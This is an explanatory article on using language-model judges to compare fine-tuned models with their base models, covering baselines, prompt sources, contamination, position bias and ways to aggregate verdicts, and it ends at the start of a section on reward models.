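# Automated pairwise evaluation of fine-tuned language models against their base models

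## What is compared, and how the method arose

Automated pairwise evaluation tests whether further training has improved a language model's answers. Suppose a company runs its customer-service assistant on a language model and trains that model further on good past replies. The company then sends the same 100 prompts to the old and new versions. A third language model reads each prompt with both answers and picks the better one or records a tie. If the new version wins 58 times, ties 12 times and loses 30 times, the company can count each tie as half a win and report a *win rate* of 64%.

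That number depends on the prompts, the models, the judge and the aggregation. The prompts are usually open-ended requests ("write an apology for a late delivery"), which can be answered well or badly but have no single correct answer. Evaluators often take them from public datasets of human preferences, hence the name *preference prompts*. The models are the *fine-tuned model*, which has had the extra training, and a *baseline* to compare it with. In the example the baseline is the *base model*, the version from which the extra training started, but a baseline could also be last month's release or another developer's model.

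The *judge* is a language model with written instructions to choose the better of two answers or rate a single answer. Some evaluators instead use a *reward model*, which developers train on human preferences to score each answer to a prompt with a single number. The answer with the higher number wins. Either method produces a *per-prompt score*, which may be a win, tie or loss, a probability of winning, or a difference between two numbers. Evaluators then aggregate the 100 per-prompt scores into one result. A win rate is enough to compare two models. To compare more, evaluators often fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model that converts pairwise results into one strength score per model.

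### What fine-tuning does to a model

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

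Fine-tuning is training that comes after pretraining on internet text. *Supervised fine-tuning* keeps the next-token objective but replaces that text with example answers for the model to imitate. *Instruction tuning* is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of requests paired with good answers, and it trains the model to reply to a request instead of continuing it.

In *preference training*, people, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two answers, and the training makes answers of the better kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on these comparisons and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, commonly using the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without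 a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer kind of fine-tuning, suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Pairwise comparisons detect both, so they are a natural test of preference training, but they also tend to favor it.

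### The two meanings of "base model"

Lambert uses "base model" to mean the model that pretraining produces. Other writers use the term for whatever checkpoint (saved version of a model) the fine-tuning started from, which may already be a polished assistant. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of fine-tuning methods, uses both senses. Its "base LLaMA model" is pretrained only, while its "SFT base" has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The looser sense is more convenient for evaluation because there is always a starting checkpoint, but the reader then needs to know which kind it was.

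The difference matters because a pretrained-only model is much easier to beat. It loses many comparisons because it rambles, repeats itself or ignores the request, and a modest amount of fine-tuning fixes that. Dubois and colleagues had people compare several versions of LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, with OpenAI's Davinci003. The pretrained version won 6.5% of the comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, which taught the model to follow instructions, raised its win rate by about 38 points to 44.3%. Preference training on human feedback then added about 11 points, bringing it to 55.1%.

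Such a gain may involve very little new knowledge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while the average grade that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its open-ended answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

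A 60% win rate over a well-tuned assistant could be more impressive than a 90% win rate over a pretrained-only checkpoint, which may mean little more than that the model now answers questions.

### Why judges compare answers instead of marking them

A program can mark a multiple-choice test using an answer key, but much of what people ask of a language model has no such key. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how contractors sorted requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering.

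One way around the problem is to have a person write a reference answer and measure how many words the model's answer shares with it. ROUGE is a common measure of this kind for summaries. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from ordinary supervised models. When they came from a better model, trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

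Grading each answer separately, say out of 10, avoids the need for a reference. But Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful in experiments on synthetic tasks. Zheng and colleagues got good results from automated judges that graded answers separately, but warned that single grades may miss subtle differences between two models and may shift when the judge model changes. Grading does scale better, since ten models need only ten sets of grades, while comparing every pair requires 45 sets of comparisons.

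A pairwise comparison doesn't measure how good either answer is on its own. One of two bad answers still wins, so the company with the 64% result doesn't yet know whether the new version is good enough for customers.

### From human labellers to automated judges

People did the judging at first. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a passage in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the result to the model without preference training 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. Ziegler and colleagues were wary of these scores because the labellers who judged the final model came from the same company as those who had supplied the training comparisons. A high score showed that the model had learned to please these labellers, but not that their judgements captured what the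 researchers cared about. The same concern arises when an automated judge both supplies the training signal and scores the result.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to general requests. They started from GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked model outputs to train a reward model. The researchers then used PPO to raise the model's reward and called the result InstructGPT. On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

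InstructGPT's 85% was partly due to its opponent having only been pretrained. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, a series of worked examples placed before the request, InstructGPT's share of wins fell to 71% (±4). The prompt alone roughly doubled GPT-3's share, from 15% to 29%. Two of the researchers had competed to write it, spending an hour each. The team also suspected that its test prompts favored InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of that model. It repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

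Human judging is expensive to repeat for every new version of a model. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for each crowdworker evaluation of a model on 805 instructions. They replaced the crowdworkers with 13 simulated annotators, made from OpenAI models under varying prompts, which cut the cost of 1,000 comparisons from $300 to $12. The simulated and human pipelines ranked the training methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but they disagreed on the order of two models with similar win rates against Davinci003. People gave a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples a win rate of 44.3% and one fine-tuned on 52,000 a win rate of 40.7%, while the simulated annotators gave them 36.7% and 39.2%.

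GPT-4 soon became a popular judge. The Vicuna Team (2023) used it to compare Vicuna-13B, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA, with other models, and reported that Vicuna did better than LLaMA and Alpaca in more than 90% of cases. In a footnote, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Zheng and colleagues extended that work into a proper study. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, excluding ties. They also acknowledged that the study emphasised helpfulness and largely neglected safety, which matters to anyone who would release a model on the basis of a high win rate.

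In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) relied on GPT-4's verdicts for their main results on summarization and dialogue. On summaries of Reddit posts, their DPO model had a win rate of about 61% and a PPO model about 57%. Both were compared with human-written summaries rather than the base model, so neither figure measures how much training had changed the model. For dialogue, they also tried a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO. They could find no prompt or sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is) at which it beat the pretrained Pythia-2.8B, so fine-tuning does not guarantee a win even over a model that has only been pretrained.

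Automated comparison is now an ordinary research tool, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes language-model judges as a practical approach to both evaluation and preference training. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects a widely used set of win rates for answer length. *The Weakest Link* (2026) uses a pairwise judge even in mathematics, to choose between two solutions that both reach the right answer. A company can run the same kind of test on requests from its own customers.

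A recent experiment closely resembles the company's test. Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models, to reason by listing options and scoring them against weighted criteria. Google's Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 then compared each fine-tuned model with its starting checkpoint on 100 decision questions. The fine-tuned model won 98 times at the smallest size (0.8 billion parameters), then 87, 82 and 79 times as the size rose, and 61 times at 27 billion. Jansen attributes the decline to the larger models already giving competitive answers before fine-tuning. Another likely reason is that the 27-billion-parameter model generated the training examples, so the small models were trained on the output of a much stronger model and the largest on its own. Jansen calls the starting checkpoints "non-fine-tuned base models" without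 saying whether they had already been instruction-tuned, and 98 wins out of 100 would be far more remarkable if they had.

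## Choosing the prompts, the baseline and the settings

An evaluator has to choose the prompts, the baseline and each model's generation settings before the judging starts. Any of these choices can make the results show an improvement that users would not notice, or hide a noticeable one.

### Where the prompts come from

Prompts usually come from a public preference dataset, a benchmark set or a company's own logs. A preference dataset contains prompts, two or more answers to each, and labels showing which answer is better. A new comparison needs only the prompts, because the models write new answers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains conversations in which people ask an assistant for help or try to get harmful answers from it. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes two other preference datasets. HelpSteer has 10,459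 single-turn prompts with human preferences, and UltraFeedback has more than a million preference labels from GPT-4.

Benchmark sets are smaller and stay fixed, so different teams can compare results. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions from five older test sets, including HH-RLHF's. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 500 difficult requests from real users, many about software, mathematics or logic. It also has 250 creative-writing requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

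A customer-service company would learn little from comparing models on logic puzzles. Its own logs better match what its users will ask, but they are biased because people stop asking for things an assistant does badly. Old requests may therefore under-represent the tasks on which a new model has improved. Other companies' logs can have odd gaps. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that a released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

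Tests with answer keys are a poor substitute for preference prompts. Gutierrez and colleagues compared pairs of models with 70 billion parameters or more, using an unweighted combination of five standard benchmarks. The combined score matched a reward model's judgment of which model was more helpful 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 78% after they reweighted individual questions to fit the reward model's ranking of other models.

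The choice among preference datasets seems to matter less, at least when the models differ widely in quality. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimated win probabilities between four models on three datasets. For each dataset they drew 20,000 prompts at random, had both models answer, scored the answers with a reward model rather than human judges, and counted how often one model outscored the other.

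| Pair (first model's win probability) | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B over Llama 8B | 74% | 72% | 75% |
| Qwen 7B over Llama 1B | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| Qwen 7B over Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 8B over Llama 1B | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Llama 8B over Qwen 0.5B | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Llama 1B over Qwen 0.5B | 79% | 79% | 82% |

Cai and Li call the estimates consistent to within ±5 points, but the lowest and highest figures for the two Llama models are ten points apart. With 20,000 prompts the sampling error is below one point, so the difference is real. (On UltraFeedback, their table wrongly gives Qwen 0.5B an 18% chance against Llama 8B; the reverse entry of 92% implies 8%.) A ten-point shift doesn't change the winner for any of these pairs, but it easily could for a fine-tuned model that beats its predecessor 54% of the time. The same reward model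 scored all three datasets, so some of the consistency may come from its biases.

### Overlap between training and test prompts

A fair test uses *held-out* prompts, which are prompts not used in training. Public datasets often copy from one another, so developers have to check for overlap. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on fine-tuning open models, describes a common check that counts a test prompt as overlapping if more than half of its tokens fall in eight-token runs that also occur in a single training prompt. By this measure, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million logged chatbot conversations, overlaps with 46.5% of AlpacaEval, or about 370 of its 805 instructions. Two other popular training sets, ShareGPT and OpenAssistant 2, overlap with 19.2% and 18.3%. Fine-tuning on the LMSYS conversations therefore trains a model on text from nearly half of the test prompts, which may not have been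 in its base model's training data.

Word matching doesn't catch reworded prompts. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected training items that posed the same problem as a test item in different words. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model, on duplicates of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model hadn't seen. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so that benchmark is a weak control. Training on texts that only resembled the puzzles barely helped.

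These were puzzles with right answers, and results may differ for open-ended requests. Still, the result is a reason to avoid the usual random split of one dataset into training and test prompts. Holding out all prompts from some customers, or a later month of logs, gives a harder test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o judged each version against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The paper treats these results as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But MMLU measures little of what matters in chat, and the extra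 data may have improved answers for people like the Arena's users. Either way, a company with different users shouldn't count on the same 26-point gain.

A subtler overlap arises when one language model writes both the training prompts and the test prompts. Even if no prompt appears in both sets, they will share topics, phrasing, length and difficulty, all of which the fine-tuned model has practised and the base model has not. The effect of this practice can be large. The *Tulu 3* developers had GPT-4o write about 30,000 training examples covering the same 25 kinds of constraint as IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check ("exactly 3 paragraphs"). When they left out these examples and other synthetic data, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while the AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 12.4 to 13.5. The model had learned a real skill, but IFEval alone would have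 overstated how widely that skill applied. If a language model wrote the training data, the test prompts should come from real users or at least from a different model.

### What a win over each baseline shows

The choice of opponent can change a win rate more than any of this. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, trained a version of Google's Gemma 7B with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval. On the same prompts, it won 11% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 79% of comparisons with the supervised checkpoint from which DPO had started (63% after a correction for answer length).

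The 79% measures the effect of preference training, because nothing else differed between the two models. A comparison with the original base model measures the effect of all the fine-tuning, including the easy gains over a pretrained-only base. Giving the base model a good prompt makes the test harder and more useful, because it shows whether the company needed to train anything.

The version now in service is the natural baseline for deciding whether to switch to a new model. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the latest training only if nothing else has changed, and a new release often also has a new base model, new data and a new system prompt. The company can still act on the result, but it won't know which change caused the difference.

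Comparing the fine-tuned model with a larger model of the same family tests whether fine-tuning can make up for smaller size. It did for the smallest InstructGPT, whose outputs human raters preferred to those of the full-size GPT-3. Models in a family may also differ in how long they were trained and in what was done after pretraining, so a loss to the larger model doesn't show that the fine-tuning failed.

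*PROMPTEVALS* (2025) compares fine-tuned Mistral and Llama 3 models with both their base models and GPT-4o on a single task, writing checks that a language model's output must pass. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned models both scored about 0.82, their base models scored about 0.41 and 0.36 respectively, and GPT-4o scored 0.68. The gain over the base models shows that the training worked, but the smaller lead over GPT-4o is more useful to a developer deciding whether to keep paying for that model.

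### Comparing models of different architectures

People often say "another architecture" when they mean a model from another family, such as Qwen instead of Llama, but the layout of the network may be the smallest difference between the two. *Tulu 3* reports results from fine-tuning several pretrained models on the same supervised data. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5%, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4%, and a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining scored 56.4%. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned models might have credited the fine-tuning with a lead of 18 or 25 points that it did not create.

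To learn which of two model families gains more from a company's training data, the company would have to fine-tune a model from each family on that data and compare each with its own base, which takes four models. Most companies want to know simply which model to buy or run, so they can compare the finished products, giving each model its own chat format and the settings its developer recommends. Both models should get the same information in the prompt. Answer limits should be set in words rather than tokens, because each family divides text into tokens differently. Price and response time should be reported with the win rate. The judge may also be more accurate on one family's answers than on another's.

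Evaluators with many candidate models often save money by comparing them all with one baseline, called an *anchor*. To test how well this works, Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 models by comparing every pair on Arena-Hard-v2.0, then tried to recover the ranking from comparisons with a single anchor. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, but 0.818 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest. Agreement was lower with o3 because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about how the others compare.

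Very weak anchors caused the same problem. Five fine-tuned candidates that all beat a pretrained-only base model almost every time may therefore look equal when they aren't. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing models directly when there are three or fewer, or when there is a natural baseline, as when a company is choosing between an old and a new version.

### Giving the base model a fair prompt

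A good prompt can prevent much of a pretrained-only model's rambling without any training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) proposed URIAL, which puts a system prompt (standing instructions) and three example answers in a polished assistant's style before the request.

They had reason to expect this to work. They went through the answers of a fine-tuned Llama 2 token by token and checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences were in words of style or caution, such as "Thank" and "However". On their own set of 1,000 instructions, base models with URIAL matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

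Later tests have been less kind to URIAL. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. For the opening question of each conversation, Llama-2-70B with URIAL again beat its fine-tuned version, by 7.61 to 7.37. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 7.71, while its fine-tuned version scored 8.96. For two smaller models, Zhao and colleagues also tried adding three more examples:

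| Model (score on the opening question) | Base, no examples | URIAL, three examples | Six examples | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.52 | 6.99 | 7.43 | 8.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.25 | 6.95 | 7.81 | 8.27 |

URIAL recovered about a third of the gap between the base and fine-tuned versions. Six examples recovered 59% of it for Mistral and 77% for Llama, but Zhao and colleagues found the extra examples by searching for ones that raised the MT-Bench score, which inflates the result. URIAL also did little for follow-up questions. Mistral scored 5.55 on these with URIAL and 5.68 without it, against 7.21 for the fine-tuned version. Examples that contained a follow-up question raised Llama's score from 5.31 to 6.44.

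In mathematics, a much smaller nudge can recover nearly all of the gain from training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of each answer. Starting Olmo-3-7B's answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained counterpart, although it didn't help with coding. The team found these openings without an answer key, by looking for ones after which repeated attempts tended to give the same answer. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the same openings more likely. Two tokens may not help as much with tasks such as writing an apology to a customer, but a developer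 who reports a 33-point gain from training should know that a two-token prefix can match it.

An evaluator can also be too generous to the base model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base version of Llama3-70B beat the instruction-tuned version by 32.7 points when the prompt contained no worked examples. With eight examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%. But the base models generated their attempts by branching to different first tokens, while the tuned models used ordinary repeated sampling. That difference could explain some of the base models' advantage, and the study leaves a comparison using the same method for both to future work.

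### Templates, sampling and length limits

A *chat template* is the set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Fine-tuned models learn one during training, but a base model may never have been trained on it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), prompts in chat format made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. Plain text can also unfairly lower the fine-tuned model's score. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), switching from plain text to the model's own template raised Llama-3.1-8B's validity score on a résumé-screening task from 0.622 to 0.781.

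However, a model's own template isn't always its best format. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying it lowered mathematical accuracy for all six models tested. *CaLLM* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, before any further training, averaged 0.21 on a set of eight tasks with its own template and 0.31 with a simpler one borrowed from the Alpaca model. The researchers used the higher figure as their baseline, since the lower one would have added 0.10 to their method's apparent benefit. On a second set of tasks, the two formats scored about the same.

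Sometimes the format changes only the size of the gap. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models beat their base versions at every size with or without the template, but at two sizes the template made the tuned model's margin much larger. The safest course is to try at least two formats for each model on separate practice prompts and keep the one that works best for that model.

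Instructions and examples in the prompt can reverse the direction of a result. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured the effect of showing models five solved questions first. The examples lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 5.67 points when the prompt only requested a direct answer, but raised it by 2.87 points when the setup forced one. In 181 of 406 pairs, the model that gained more under one setup gained less under the other. A company that has spent months adjusting a system prompt to suit its old model faces a similar problem. Running both models under both the old and the new system prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training.

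Testing at a high temperature tends to give the fine-tuned model a larger lead. Zhao and colleagues found that the Mistral base model, with no examples, scored 6.61 on MT-Bench at temperature 0 with a repetition penalty, close to its 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, while the fine-tuned version did about equally well at every setting. The test should use the temperature the product will run at, because users will benefit from the larger lead only if the product also runs at a high temperature.

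Length limits matter because a pretrained-only model may answer well and then keep going, writing a new question and answering it too. A stopping rule that cuts the text where the new question begins keeps the respectable answer and removes the rambling before the output is judged. The base models in *PROMPTEVALS* often hit the token limit before finishing, which accounts for some of the doubling after fine-tuning. A tight limit can also penalize the better answer. The "Okay" opening lengthened Olmo's responses from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, so a cap of 5,000 would have cut off many of them. Evaluators should report how often each model hit the limit.

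| Baseline | Question that the comparison answers | Does it isolate the fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Same-size base model, bare request | Did fine-tuning improve the answers? | Yes, but if the base is pretrained only, much of the gain may be learning to answer at all |
| Same base model, well prompted | Was training necessary, or would a better prompt have been enough? | Yes, and it removes some of the gain that prompting could supply |
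| Supervised checkpoint before preference training | What did preference training add? | Yes, for that stage |
| Version now in service | Should the company switch? | Only if nothing else has changed |
| Larger model of the same family | Can fine-tuning make up for smaller size? | No, because size and often training differ |
| Model of another architecture | Which model should the company buy or run? | No, because size, data and post-training may all differ |

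## How an automated judge scores one pair of answers

Suppose one of the company's 100 prompts asks for an apology to a customer whose delivery is three days late. The old and new versions of the assistant each write one. The evaluator removes anything that identifies the models, labels the answers A and B, and sends them to the judge with the prompt and instructions.

Lambert reprints the instructions that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench. The judge has to pick the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. It writes a short comparison and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. It must also ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. A company can add its own criteria, for example that an apology must not promise a refund the customer isn't entitled to.

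The judge writes its comparison before its verdict because a language model writes one token at a time, so a verdict written first can't depend on reasons written after it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judges changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Judges that had to give a verdict without an explanation were generally less consistent. When the answers were close in quality, the effect depended on the judge. Qwen3-30B did 52% worse without an explanation, while DeepSeek-V3 did about as well or better.

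Feng and colleagues also had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every comparison of answers to that question, which cut the rate of inconsistent verdicts by 16%. Without fixed criteria, a judge may reward warmth in one comparison and brevity in the next. The company has only one pair of answers per prompt, but it can still use the same criteria for both orders of the two answers.

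### Combining the two orders

After the first verdict, the evaluator starts a new conversation with the judge and shows it the same two answers with the labels exchanged. Each verdict becomes a number from the fine-tuned model's point of view: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The per-prompt score is the average of the two:

score = (result in the first order + result in the second order) / 2

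Under this formula, two wins give 1, a win and a tie give 0.75, and a win and a loss give 0.5. Zheng and colleagues suggested a stricter rule that declares a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, so a win and a tie would count as a tie.

Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict. The evaluator can ask for one directly or, with some models, read the probability that the next token is "A" rather than "B". Suppose the judge gives the new apology an 80% chance of being better when it appears first, but only 45% when the old apology appears first. The judge has then picked whichever answer came first in both orders.

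If the evaluator uses only the verdicts, the new model has one win and one loss, and its score is 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives (0.80 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.625, because the new apology's probability was further above 0.5 in one order than it was below 0.5 in the other. Half the gap between the two probabilities, about 0.18, is a rough measure of how much an answer gained from coming first. A judge's stated probabilities can be badly off, so 0.625 isn't necessarily the chance that a customer would prefer the new apology. Checking the probabilities' accuracy requires comparing them with human choices.

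### How often the order decides the verdict

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured it without human labels in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Swapping the order of two summaries can't change which is better, so a judge that prefers a different summary after the swap must have been wrong at least once.

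The researchers had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, with each summary limited to about a tenth of the article's length. Six pairs of models and 200 articles made 1,200 pairs of summaries. Four judges compared each pair in both orders and had to choose a winner. The researchers ran the test twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. The table shows how often each judge's preference reversed.

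| Judge | Article first | Summaries first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 33% |

A judge that chose at random would reverse itself on half the pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first reversed itself slightly more often than that. Even the lowest reversal rate, 24%, means that at least 12% of that judge's verdicts were wrong, because each reversed pair contains at least one error. The true error rate could be much higher, since a judge can also be wrong in both orders.

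The direction of the bias depended mostly on the prompt layout. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. With the article last, it chose the second summary both times in 26% of pairs and the first both times in 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. An evaluator can't measure a judge's position bias once and subtract it from later results, because a new prompt layout may reverse it.

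These summaries were close in length and probably in quality, which makes the test harder than many comparisons with a base model. Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges on easy pairs, which came from six models of very different ability, and on hard pairs, which came from repeated runs of a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of inconsistent verdicts ranged from 7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 28% (Claude 3 Haiku) on easy pairs, and from 25% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 57% (Llama 3.1 8B) on hard pairs. These figures include pairs that a judge called a tie in only one of the two orders.

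Most pairs should therefore be easy to judge when a fine-tuned model is compared with a pretrained-only base. Most will be hard when the model is a small update to an already polished assistant, which is the comparison companies make most often before a release.

On its own, letting the judge declare a tie often increased disagreement between the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, disagreement rose in six of the eight combinations. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but in another 26% it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option for only one pair in 1,200, yet its reversals rose from 53% to 70%, so merely offering a tie changed how it chose between the summaries.

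It worked better to have the judges rate informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency separately, to have them analyze both summaries in writing before comparing them, and to let them declare a tie on each criterion. This cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% compared with rating the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. But the judges named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and called 51% to 67% of them ties in both orders. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether those summaries were equally good or the judges called ties even when one was better.

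Most of the remaining disagreement was about informativeness, because judging it requires checking what each summary left out. The median disagreement was 43% on informativeness and 4% on fluency. The company will probably see similar disagreement if it asks a judge which of two replies covers a customer's problem more fully.

### What happens when reversals count as ties

The simplest way to handle a reversal is to give each model half a win. Let f be the share of pairs on which the verdict reverses, and let w be the fine-tuned model's share of wins among the other pairs, assuming the judge never declares a tie. Then:

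win rate = (1 − f) × w + f / 2

Counting the judge's reversals as ties pulls the win rate toward 50%, more so when the judge is less consistent. Suppose the fine-tuned model wins 70% of the pairs on which the judge is consistent. Its overall win rate is 65% if the judge reverses itself on 24% of all pairs, and 59% if the judge reverses itself on 53%. Counting reversals as ties can't change which model is ahead, but it can make a substantial improvement look minor.

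Always putting the same model's answer first is much worse. A judge might pick whichever answer comes first on 24% of the pairs. If the two models are equally good and the new model's answer always comes first, the new model wins all of those pairs and half of the rest, for a win rate of 62%. A company could then release the new model because of a lead that came entirely from the order of the answers.

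Randomly choosing one answer order for each prompt removes position bias on average and takes half as many judge calls as running both orders. However, the result is noisier, and the evaluator can't tell how often swapping the answers would have reversed the judge's verdict.

Other evaluators leave reversed pairs out of the win rate. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, uses a judge to compare 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders. It reports the order-sensitive pairs separately and excludes them from the aggregate score. In the example above, this method would give a win rate of 70% with either judge.

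Leaving pairs out has its own drawback, because the 70% then describes only the prompts on which the judge's verdict was consistent. If the verdict reversed on 53% of pairs, the 70% covers less than half the prompts, but a reader might take it for a broad improvement. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting wins, losses, ties and reversals separately. The reversals are also good candidates for human review, since the judge gave no consistent verdict on them.

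### Separate marks

An evaluator can also have the judge mark each answer separately, say out of 10, and subtract one mark from the other. The order then can't matter because the judge never sees the answers together. Marks also always produce a consistent ranking, whereas a pairwise judge could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles are rare once the evaluator has removed reversals. Zarei and colleagues looked for them among sets of three summaries on which a judge had been consistent for every pair, and found them in at most 1.7% of sets.

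The main weakness of marks is that they are coarse. A judge that gives most competent answers 8 out of 10 will produce many ties, even when it would clearly prefer one answer if it saw both together. Averaging several marks for each answer, or asking for decimals, reduces ties, but the extra precision may not reflect a real difference in quality.

### Reward models

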